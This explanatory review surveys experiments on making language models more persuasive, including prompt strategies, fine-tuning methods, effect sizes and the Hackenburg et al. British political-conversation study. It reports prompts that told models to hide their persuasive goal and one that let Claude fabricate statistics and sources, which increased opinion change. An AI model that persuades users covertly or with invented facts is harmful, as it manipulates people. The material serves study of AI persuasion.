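# Can prompting alone make a language model more persuasive, and how does it compare with fine-tuning?

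## Prompting, fine-tuning and how persuasion is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether text from these models can change what people think or do, mostly in politics, public health, marketing, charity and the spread or correction of false claims. A 2024 review of these experiments by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, found that the models most often persuaded about as well as human writers, and sometimes better.

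The two main ways to make a language model more persuasive are to write better instructions for it (prompting) and to train it further (fine-tuning). Prompting takes minutes and works on almost any chatbot. Fine-tuning requires example data, computing power, and either a copy of the model or a provider that sells training as a service. If prompting alone produces most of the gain in persuasiveness, nearly anyone can get it. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2024 and early 2026, and newer models may respond differently to either method.

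### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output text. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of powerful models, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's prediction with the actual next piece of text, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeating this an enormous number of times. After that, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download and alter such an "open-weight" model. Others keep the weights on their own servers.

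The first round of training, on text from the web, produces a model that continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later rounds, gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. An *unmodified model* is a released model whose weights the user has not changed, so it has already had this further training. Its *safeguards* are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests.

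A prompt is text that the model receives as input. In a chat, the user's messages, the model's replies and the system prompt each have a different role. The system prompt is a message at the start that contains standing instructions and that the user normally doesn't see. Software joins all the messages into one sequence, which the model continues. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a system prompt that tells the model to convince users that cats are better than dogs, and to "persuade as if your life depends on it".

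A *basic prompt* contains only an instruction to persuade, such as "be as persuasive as you can". A *structured prompt* also specifies how, by naming a strategy, a role, a series of steps or a kind of evidence. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the cats-and-dogs prompt also includes an instruction to build on the user's own reasoning, which adds a little structure.

Neither kind of prompt changes the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) separates the two terms so that regulators can tell whether someone has altered a model or only a product built on it. It defines the model as the trained weights and the architecture that specifies how to apply them. This definition excludes prompts, system prompts and the intermediate results that the model computes while processing them, which disappear once the computation is over. A new conversation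 without the prompt therefore uses the same model as before.

*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's weights. The change persists in every later conversation, even when nobody asks for persuasion. Many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that takes less computing power. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones to work alongside them. Sun and colleagues count the additional weights as part of the model because training produced them and they have no use on their own. By that definition, LoRA also changes the model's weights, so it counts as fine-tuning.

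### Training a model to persuade

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example texts or conversations. The training program feeds it a conversation up to the point where a reply is due, then adjusts the weights to make each word of the example reply more probable. As Lambert explains, this is the same calculation as in the first round of training, except that the program usually ignores errors in predicting the user's side, so the model learns only to respond. To train for persuasion, developers collect arguments or conversations that persuaded people. The weakness of this method is that the model learns everything the examples have in common, such as length, tone and favourite phrases, whether or not those features helped persuade anyone.

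*Preference optimization* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. In the best-known version, direct preference optimization, training minimizes this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, the worse one by more. What the model learns depends heavily on who marked the answers. If readers marked the answer that sounded more convincing, the model learns to sound convincing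 to readers, which may not be the same as changing their minds.

*Reward-model re-ranking* uses a second model, which a developer trains on comparisons or on the results of past conversations to score candidate replies. For each reply, the first model writes several candidates, the second scores them, and the software sends the one with the highest score. Lambert calls the general technique best-of-N sampling and stresses that it does not change the underlying model.

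Re-ranking therefore lies between prompting and fine-tuning. Like prompting, it leaves the writing model's weights unchanged, so it works even on a closed model. Like fine-tuning, it requires data on what persuades people and a training run, but the training changes the scoring model's weights. The scorer can only choose among the replies the writer produces, so it helps little when they are nearly identical. Generating a dozen candidates also takes about twelve times as much compute as generating one. An operator can avoid this extra compute by fine-tuning the writer on the winning replies, which turns the method into SFT.

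### Four things that researchers call persuasion

The easiest measures use only the text. Software can count emotional or moral words, estimate how hard the text is to read, or label rhetorical techniques. Another such measure is *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims that a model makes in a conversation. These measures describe how a prompt or a training run changed the writing, but they don't measure how readers respond. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues reviewed, model-written fact-checks used fewer persuasive techniques than fact-checks by human experts, but readers preferred them because they seemed more objective.

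*Perceived persuasiveness* is how convincing readers or model judges rate a text, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion. The judges may score one text on a scale or pick the stronger of two. These ratings are quick to collect and capture something about quality, but a reader can admire an argument and keep the opposite opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools seven studies, warns that such ratings may overestimate persuasive success because people give socially desirable answers or the situation is hypothetical. Ratings from model judges are even less reliable. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's scores for a set of arguments correlated poorly with how much the same arguments changed people's opinions.

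*Attitude change* is the shift in a person's stated opinion after a message or conversation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses a definition from psychology, a change in the direction or strength of a person's evaluations of an object, idea or policy. Someone who moves from mild to firm support therefore counts, as does someone who switches sides. Of the four measures, this comes closest to what most people mean by persuasion. However, most experiments measure opinion minutes after the conversation and never again, and a change in stated opinion may not change how someone votes or what they buy.

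A *persuasion attempt* is a reply that argues for a position, whether or not it succeeds. Chang and colleagues distinguish attempts from successes, and they count attempts because they want to know how readily a model starts arguing, especially when nobody told it to. A high attempt rate doesn't show that a model is persuasive, since it could argue in every reply and convince nobody. A low rate can simply mean that the safeguards worked and the model refused.

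Two experiments can both report that a method "increased persuasion" while measuring almost unrelated things. For example, fine-tuning could double the number of persuasion attempts while attitude change stays the same.

### From opinions to effect sizes

People's answers drift between one survey question and the next, and some participants guess what the researcher hopes to see. A before-and-after comparison mixes this drift with the effect of the message. The remedy is to assign people at random to a treatment group, which gets the message, or to a control group, which does not; in the British political experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the control group had no persuasive conversation. Then:

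persuasive effect = mean opinion after treatment − mean opinion in the control group

Suppose people rate their support for a new tram line from 0 to 100. A control group averages 50, a group that talks with a model given a basic prompt averages 58, and a group that talks with the same model given a structured prompt averages 60. The persuasive effects are 8 and 10 points, so the structured prompt adds 2 points, which researchers usually report as 2 percentage points. This is also a relative gain of 25 percent, because 2 is a quarter of 8. Both numbers are correct, but 25 percent sounds much more impressive. The relative gain also depends heavily on the size of the basic prompt's effect. If the two effects had been 2 and 4 points, the same 2-point gain would have been a relative gain of 100 percent.

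Points on a 100-point scale are hard to compare with points on a 7-point scale. Cohen's d, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, gets around this by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the calculation combines the spread within the two groups. If the answers about the tram line have a standard deviation of 25, the structured prompt has a d of 10 / 25 = 0.40 against the control group and 2 / 25 = 0.08 against the basic prompt. Cohen's rule of thumb called 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so the 25 percent gain over the basic prompt is tiny by this standard. An experiment would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical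 significance. Experiments with a hundred people per group provide little evidence about which of two decent prompts is better.

### The four-cell comparison

The tram example also shows why a structured prompt should be compared with a basic prompt rather than with the control group. The structured prompt appears to add 10 points over the control group, but a capable model given a one-sentence prompt to argue for the tram line would produce 8 of them. The structure adds only the other 2. Likewise, a fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model, under the same prompt, before the extra training.

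Combining the two baselines gives a *four-cell comparison*, which tests the same model with a basic and a structured prompt, each with and without fine-tuning. Suppose the tram researchers also fine-tune their model and measure an effect of 9 points with the basic prompt and 13 with the structured one.

| Persuasive effect, in points | Basic prompt | Structured prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
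| Unmodified model | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Effect of fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | Interaction: 2 |

The effect of the prompt is the difference across a row, and the effect of fine-tuning is the difference down a column. The interaction, (13 − 9) − (10 − 8) = 2, is how much one effect depends on the other. It is positive here, so the fine-tuned model gains more from the structured prompt than the unmodified model does. An interaction of zero would mean the two gains add up. A negative one would suggest that they overlap, as might happen if the prompt asks for more facts and fine-tuning has already taught the model to supply them.

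The interaction is also the hardest of the three to estimate precisely, because its estimate includes the random error of all four cells. Detecting a 2-point interaction in this example would take about 4,900 people per cell, twice as many as detecting a 2-point prompt effect in one row. A modest experiment that finds no significant interaction is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

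Missing cells can lead readers to misinterpret a result. Someone who compares only the top left cell with the bottom right finds a difference of 5 points and may credit all of it to fine-tuning, although fine-tuning under the basic prompt accounts for 1 point, the structured prompt for 2 and the interaction for the other 2. An experiment confined to the top row can measure the effect of a prompt but not of training, and one that compares a fine-tuned model with a different, larger model does not fill the table at all. Interpreting any experiment on persuasive models therefore requires knowing first which of the four cells it filled, and then which of the four measures it used.

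## First tests of persuasion prompts, on texts and on readers

The first tests of persuasion prompts did not change the models' weights, so they fill at most the top row of the four-cell table. Some measured only how a prompt changed a model's wording, while others had people read the output and report their opinions. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier and developers have since replaced them, so the comparisons between prompts are more useful today than the scores.

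### What prompts do to the wording

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, tested how much a prompt can make a model's wording more or less persuasive. They collected short English texts that had some persuasive purpose, including propaganda passages from news articles, clickbait headlines, US presidential debates and appeals for charity. GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral rewrote each text to sound more or less persuasive at about the same length. For each of the 2,697 pairs, three annotators picked the text with the more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which gives a score between −3 and 3.

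Annotators were told to judge whether a text was trying to persuade and to ignore whether it had worked on them, so the scores describe style. Words typical of the "more persuasive" texts included "truly", "must" and "shocking", while those typical of the "less persuasive" texts included "might", "potentially" and "seems".

Making a text less persuasive was easier than making it more persuasive. When models were prompted to reduce persuasiveness, the annotators' choices closely matched that intention for every model. The match was weaker when models were prompted to increase it, and there was no real agreement for arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made these texts difficult for both models and annotators. The forum posts may also have had less room for improvement, because the researchers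 had picked only those with many upvotes.

To test more prompts without hiring annotators each time, the researchers trained a small model to predict the annotators' scores and applied it to rewrites of 200 new texts. All five models tested toned down the persuasive language when given the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and a plain request to paraphrase. Annotators confirmed this for Llama 3, scoring the originals 1.13 points more persuasive on average. But the originals already used loaded language, and almost any plain paraphrase of a clickbait headline loses some of its force, so the result doesn't show that a default assistant would also tone down ordinary prose.

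Adding one sentence to the system prompt that gave Llama 3 a role changed its tone, even though the sentence didn't mention persuasion. As a tabloid journalist, the model typically made texts more persuasive than the originals, even when it was still asked only to paraphrase them, while as a journalist for a scientific magazine it used much less persuasive language. Among the right-wing politician roles, the more extreme ones produced more persuasive wording, and only the centre-right one made the texts less persuasive on average.

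A prompt can also specify what the text should contain. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) studied rationales, the short explanations a model gives for a choice. Their models read two arguments for the same side of a debate, picked the better one and explained why. In human comparisons, the most persuasive rationales tended to include contrast, meaning they also explained what was wrong with the rejected argument.

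Elaraby and colleagues then tried two ways to improve Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model that rarely did this. One was a prompt that required two sentences in favour of the chosen argument and two against the other. The second was self-refinement, in which the model judged whether its own rationale was convincing and rewrote it if not. GPT-4 compared the results with each other and with rationales from six other models, and the comparisons gave each version an average rank from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

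| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, original prompt | 4.31 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, self-refinement | 5.15 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, prompt for contrast and detail | 6.65 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, original prompt | 7.89 |

The prompt for contrast and detail closed about two thirds of the gap to a model ten times as large. The gain from self-refinement is hard to tell from noise, because the test used only 30 pairs of arguments and the ranks had a standard deviation of almost 3. In an example from Elaraby and colleagues, the model rated its first rationale good enough and left it unchanged. Self-refinement works only if a model can detect when its own text is weak, which this model may not have been able to do.

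Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied which persuasive techniques newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, use when nobody asks for persuasion, and how a persuasion prompt changes the mix. They simulated 6,000 conversations, with a model playing the user. The conversations began with questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. The chatbot either had minimal instructions or was told to act as a persuasive person and respond as persuasively as possible. Another model labelled the techniques in each reply from a list of 40.

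Even without the persuasion prompt, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The prompt mostly increased the use of techniques that were already common. Logical appeals rose from 68.9 to 77.4 percent of replies, and framing, the choice of which aspects to emphasise, rose by 18.4 percentage points from 34.3 percent. "Reflective thinking", which encourages users to think a question through for themselves, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 percent.

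The near-universal rate reflects the breadth of the list as much as the behavior of the models. Giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, so an explanation of why the sky is blue could qualify. Logical appeals were most common (82 percent) in conversations that started from a forum for simple explanations.

By default, the assistants that Pauli and colleagues tested toned persuasion down, while those that Poungpeth and colleagues tested used it constantly. The results probably differ because the teams counted different things. Annotators in the first experiment looked for emotional and loaded language, which a default assistant tends to remove. The labels in the second were mostly for reasons and evidence, which a default assistant supplies unasked. If reasons and evidence are what change people's minds, a persuasion prompt has less left to add.

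### Anthropic's four prompts

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an experiment in April 2024 that compared prompts by how far they moved readers' opinions. It involved 3,832 people and 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration and the moderation of online content. Each topic had a claim on either side, which made 56 claims. Five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims, using four prompts:

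- *Compelling case*: write an argument that would convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or even opposed.
- *Expert role*: act as an expert persuasive writer and combine appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
- *Logical reasoning*: justify the claim with convincing logic.
- *Deceptive*: write a compelling argument, with freedom to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, then rated their support again. An argument's score was the average change among the three people who read it.

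The deceptive prompt produced the largest changes overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, which is evidence against the expert role. However, the effect of each prompt varied between models. Anthropic drew no separate conclusion about the compelling case, which is the nearest of the four to a basic prompt. Comparing the other prompts with it would show how much their more specific instructions added.

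The deceptive prompt both allowed fabrication and steered the model towards facts, statistics and sources, so its result doesn't show whether lies persuade better than the truth. Precise numbers may impress readers whether or not they are true. Separating the two effects would have required a fifth prompt that asked for real statistics. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which telling a model to argue without facts or evidence cut its persuasive effect by more than half, which is some evidence that factual content matters a lot. If factual content explains the deceptive prompt's advantage, deception helps because the model can always invent a statistic to support its argument.

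The experiment was also small for comparing prompts, despite its thousands of participants. With 56 claims and three readers per argument, each prompt had 168 readers per model, or 840 across all five models. Comparing two groups of 168 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The claim that different prompts suit different models is based on groups of this size, so it is less certain than the overall ranking.

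The control is also weak. Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their views. This rules out purely random answering, but participants may still have wanted to please the researchers. Someone who moves from 4 to 5 on a question about space exploration to seem open-minded would be unlikely to do the same on the freezing point of water. A general wish to please should inflate all four prompts' scores about equally, so it casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their order.

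Most participants didn't move or moved up by one point, and Anthropic warns that people may have stayed close to their first answer. The topics were mainly relevant to the United States, everyone read a single message in English, and nobody measured opinions later. Human-written arguments had the highest average score, though the difference from Claude 3 Opus, the highest-scoring model, was not statistically significant. That comparison used the average of the four prompts, so it understates Opus's score with its best prompt.

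Anthropic released the claims, arguments and scores as a public dataset, which other developers later used to train small models to persuade.

### Four strategies on immigration and schooling

Political opinions are harder to move than opinions on space exploration, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, chose two divisive subjects. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and with another 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. The model always argued against the participant's existing position, apart from those who began neutral. A quarter of a century of campaign advice would suggest that tailoring a message helps, and a well-known theory in psychology holds that people change their minds more when they engage actively with an argument. The four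 strategies put these ideas to work:

- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's demographics and political views;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly, with the same personal information;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change and was not allowed to introduce new arguments.

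Argyle and her co-authors predicted that the effects would increase in this order. Control groups read or chatted about board games instead.

All four moved people towards the model's position by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, except that the motivational interview had no significant effect on views about immigration. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had about the same effect, although they had been predicted to differ. The motivational interview was predicted to be the most persuasive but was often the least.

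Each strategy had just over 300 participants per subject, but Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points. They needed far smaller groups than in the tram example because they asked everyone the same policy questions before and after, which removes much of the variation between people. Large differences are therefore unlikely, though small ones may exist.

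The four strategies may have had similar effects partly because GPT-4, once assigned a position, seems to have made much the same points whatever the format. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each text or conversation in one sentence, the summaries overlapped heavily across the strategies.

This experiment can't show whether structured prompts beat basic ones, because all four prompts were structured. Even the prompt for the generic message gave GPT-4 the role of an expert in persuasive messages and a series of steps to follow, and the other three combined a role with steps or tactics. If this structure had added a point to every strategy's result, the differences between the strategies would be the same.

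An older experiment comes closer to measuring what a better prompt adds. Noels and colleagues report that Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3 write propaganda articles and asked people whether they agreed with the main claim. Agreement was 24.4 percent among people who read no article and 43.5 percent among those who read one by GPT-3. It reached 46.4 percent with an edited prompt that stated the claim more clearly and used cleaned-up example articles. The better prompt thus added about 3 points to the 19-point gain from the original prompt.

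### Do the prompts only make texts longer?

A model told to be more persuasive may simply write more, which leaves room for more reasons. Pauli and colleagues therefore asked for rewrites of similar length, but the models still wrote slightly more when told to be more persuasive and less when told to be less persuasive. The difference in length alone had a correlation of 0.388 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.845 for the trained scoring model. Length therefore predicts part of the ratings, but much less than the wording as a whole does.

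Without a length limit, GPT-4's predicted scores rose considerably. The tests of the tabloid journalist and politician roles had no length limit either, so some of the difference between those roles could come from length. The scoring model was also trained on pairs of similar length, so its scores for much longer rewrites are less certain.

Length cannot explain everything, though. Elaraby and colleagues repeated their analysis on rationales whose word counts were within 20 percent of each other. Contrast was still significantly more common in the persuasive group, but new information, which had also seemed to help, no longer made a significant difference. This check covered only the original rationales. The prompt that raised the small model's rank asked for both contrast and four sentences, so both may have contributed to the gain.

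Length looks like an even weaker explanation for the effects on readers' opinions. Anthropic's prompts all asked for about 250 words but differed in effect. In the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, six turns of conversation did no better than a single message.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the strength of the persuasion prompt while keeping the explanations roughly the same length. Their 320 participants guessed whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The wording differed measurably between the styles, but the participants' accuracy did not differ significantly.

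Accuracy is a poor measure of persuasion, however. An explanation can leave people's accuracy unchanged if it convinces them to follow the model both when it is right and when it is wrong, and Marusich and colleagues found that people with explanations relied on the predictions more in both cases. With only 80 people per condition, the experiment could also have missed modest differences between the styles. It shows that more persuasive wording need not make decisions much better or worse, but it doesn't settle whether such wording changes opinions.

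### Do ratings of wording predict changes of opinion?

Early results give reasons to doubt that ratings of persuasiveness predict attitude change. If ratings did predict it, researchers could test hundreds of prompts cheaply and try only the best on readers. Pauli and colleagues' rewriting prompt suggested emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration, and annotators rated the results as more persuasive for most kinds of text. But Anthropic's readers responded more to logic and evidence than to rhetoric and emotion. Someone who chose a prompt by the annotators' scores might well have picked the style that changed fewer minds. The two experiments used different texts and topics, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

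Similarly, a model judge can apparently reproduce people's ratings of a text fairly well and still be bad at predicting whether the text will change their opinions. In Elaraby and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 ranked the models in almost the same order as human raters did, with only two pairs of adjacent models swapped. But Anthropic's attempt to replace its human readers with models failed. Anthropic suggests this may be because models are biased towards their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

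The review by Noels and colleagues contains two further examples, both about personalised messages. Matz and colleagues found that matching a message to people's personalities had smaller and less consistent effects on how much they would pay or donate than on how persuasive they found the message. Doudkin and colleagues used simulated people to predict how personalised chatbots would affect environmentally friendly behaviour. The simulation predicted a significant improvement, but real participants showed none.

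All this makes it risky to treat persuasiveness ratings as a substitute for attitude change, but it doesn't show that the ratings are useless. Testing that would require both ratings and opinion changes for the same texts, across many prompts. Part of this test is already possible, because Argyle and colleagues asked participants both how persuasive the message felt and what they now thought about the policy, and published the survey data.

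### Why results differ between experiments

The experiments also differ in model, topic and format, any of which could matter more than the prompt. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* tried to separate these influences by pooling 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. On average, the two were about equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations. But the results varied widely, and the analysis attributes about 76 percent of that variation to real differences between the experiments and the rest to chance.

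Neither the model, the topic, nor the format (single message or conversation) significantly explained the variation between experiments on its own, but together they explained about 82 percent of it. In this combined analysis, conversations did much better than single messages, and health topics did better than politics.

These figures are uncertain, as noted in the meta-analysis, because 12 results are very few for estimating the effects of three factors at once. The factors also overlap. Every result for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 came from a single message, and every result for Claude came from a conversation, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from that of the format. The GPT-3 family ranks above GPT-4 in the combined analysis, more likely because of this overlap than because of the models themselves.

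The factors tested did not include prompt wording. Even if they had, each prompt was used with only one experiment's model, topic and format, so a prompt that looks better across experiments may have had a better model or an easier topic. A fair comparison needs the same model, the same issues and far more participants, as when Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts in Britain.

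## Eight prompts tried on British adults in political conversations

In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested each of eight prompts in about 10,000 political conversations with British adults. Software picked the prompt at random for each conversation, so the models, issues and participants were similar on average across the eight groups.

### Three experiments, 19 models and 707 issues

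The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. All were English-speaking adults in the UK who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Early versions of the article listed 76,977 participants, counting people once for each experiment they joined.

Each person received a political position, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. They only had to complete two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control groups mostly chatted with a model about everyday subjects such as pets, phones and homework.

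In the first experiment, participants had two conversations. In one, they discussed one of ten issues from opinion polls with one of 13 models, ranging from a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion weights to GPT-4o. In the other, they discussed one of 697 other issues with GPT-4o. The second experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the third used GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

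The researchers had given most of the open-weight models general conversation training unrelated to persuasion. In the second and third experiments, about half of the conversations used for the prompt results also involved reward-model re-ranking. This applied to all eight prompts alike, so it is unlikely to explain why some did better than others.

Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between groups. This could bias the results if, for example, people who disliked being lectured left early. But when Hackenburg and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as not having changed their mind, the best prompt's advantage over the basic one fell only from 2.29 to 2.20 points.

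### One sentence against seven strategies

Every prompt began with the same instructions. They named the position and told the model to persuade the user to support it, or to support it more if the user already agreed. They also told the model not to reveal this goal. The basic prompt added only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The seven structured prompts gave the model the role of a canvasser, someone who talks to voters on behalf of a campaign. Each named a speciality and listed tactics:

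- *Information*: lead with the strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the user is unlikely to know, cite specific studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of an emotional one.
- *Debate*: behave like a professional advocate, rebut the user's counter-arguments and combine several of 13 kinds of argument found in British parliamentary debates, such as appeals to authority, cost-benefit analysis and comparisons with other countries.
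- *Norms*: show that people in the user's community and figures they respect support the position, with local statistics where possible.
- *Storytelling*: tell an emotional story about someone the model "spoke to recently" online, and invite the user to share one in return.
- *Moral reframing*: find out which moral values matter to the user, such as fairness or loyalty, and present the position as a way to uphold them.
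- *Deep canvassing*: ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and start to argue only after understanding the user's view.
- *Mega*: use any mixture of the six strategies above, all described in full, and switch between them as needed.

These strategies come from research on how people persuade each other, and some are a poor fit for a chatbot. A model has no real acquaintances to tell a story about, so the storytelling prompt in effect asks it to invent someone.

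### What each prompt added

The table shows how each prompt performed relative to the basic prompt, first averaged over all three experiments and then in the third alone, which used the newest models. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Prompt | Difference from basic prompt, all experiments (points) | Difference from basic prompt, third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
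|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Averaged over all experiments, each difference has a margin of error of about 0.45 points. Three of the seven structured prompts clearly beat a one-sentence prompt, two made no difference, and two did worse. Whether adding structure to a prompt makes a model more persuasive therefore depends on the instructions it adds.

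Compared with the control group, the basic prompt moved people 8.34 points towards the model's position and the information prompt moved them 10.60 points. The one-sentence instruction thus produced 79 percent of the effect of the best prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues report the same result as a relative gain of 27 percent:

relative gain = 2.29 / 8.34 = 0.27

Subtracting the two totals gives 10.60 − 8.34 = 2.26 points, slightly less than the 2.29 in the table. This is not a mistake. The researchers had four sets of conversations, two from the first experiment and one from each of the others. They averaged the results over the four sets and gave more weight to the more precise ones, with each weight equal to 1 divided by the squared standard error. For the difference between the information prompt and the basic prompt, this gives:

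(4.3 × 1.41 + 6.3 × 2.65 + 3.6 × 2.05 + 4.5 × 2.81) / (4.3 + 6.3 + 3.6 + 4.5) = 2.29

The totals of 10.60 and 8.34 come from separate averages comparing each prompt with the control groups. The standard errors in those comparisons also depend on the control groups, so the four sets get different weights, and the average of the differences may not equal the difference between the averages.

The information prompt beat the basic prompt in all four sets, but it didn't always come first. In the conversations about the ten poll issues, the debate prompt added 1.97 points and the information prompt 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The best and worst prompts were 6.3 points apart in the third experiment, compared with about 3 points in the earlier conversations. The gap may have widened because newer models carry out a strategy more thoroughly, whether it helps or not.

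Deep canvassing probably did badly because it leaves less of the conversation for making claims. In the third experiment, models with this prompt wrote more messages than those with the basic prompt but made only about half as many claims. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which also relied on questions, did badly too. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies might still work well for human canvassers, for example if people find an AI less empathic.

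The mega prompt contained every tactic in the information prompt but added about a point less. In the third experiment, models that could choose their own strategy made 12.4 claims per conversation, compared with 21.8 for models given the information prompt. The models apparently failed to identify the most effective strategy or to use it consistently. A user who knows that evidence works can therefore make a model more persuasive by asking for evidence than by letting it choose the strategy.

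In the first experiment, about half of the prompts also included the user's initial rating and written explanation. This made no measurable difference for the ten poll issues and added 0.62 points for the other 697. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all three experiments, some of which also used personal data in training and re-ranking. Argyle and colleagues' comparison of tailored and generic messages was too small to detect an effect of this size.

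Switching from a single message to a conversation increased persuasion more than any of these prompts did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage with GPT-4. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

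### Do more facts explain the difference?

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the better prompts work by making the model supply more information. To test this, they had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77 in the final manuscript and 0.76 in the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The manuscript's interval for this correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is this wide because the correlation is calculated from only eight prompts, however many people talked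 to the models.

Because the prompts were randomly assigned, we can conclude that the information prompt caused models to make more claims and caused larger changes of opinion. The experiment doesn't show that the additional claims caused the additional change, because the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned. The same prompt also told the models to sound authoritative, use analogies, answer common misconceptions and avoid emotional appeals, and any of these could have helped. A direct test would keep the rest of the prompt fixed and randomly assign models to make, say, 5, 10 or 20 claims.

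The results for individual prompts suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, that would make it about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Many of its claims were presumably about how many people support a policy, which may persuade less than reasons to support it.

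Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. In the third experiment, models made 17.5 more claims with the information prompt than with the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, that would predict a gain of more than 5 points, but the actual gain was 2.8, or 0.16 per additional claim. With GPT-4o on the 697 issues in the first experiment, the information prompt added only 6.4 claims but 2.65 points, or 0.41 per additional claim. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, but a model that already makes 20 claims may become only slightly more persuasive by making 30.

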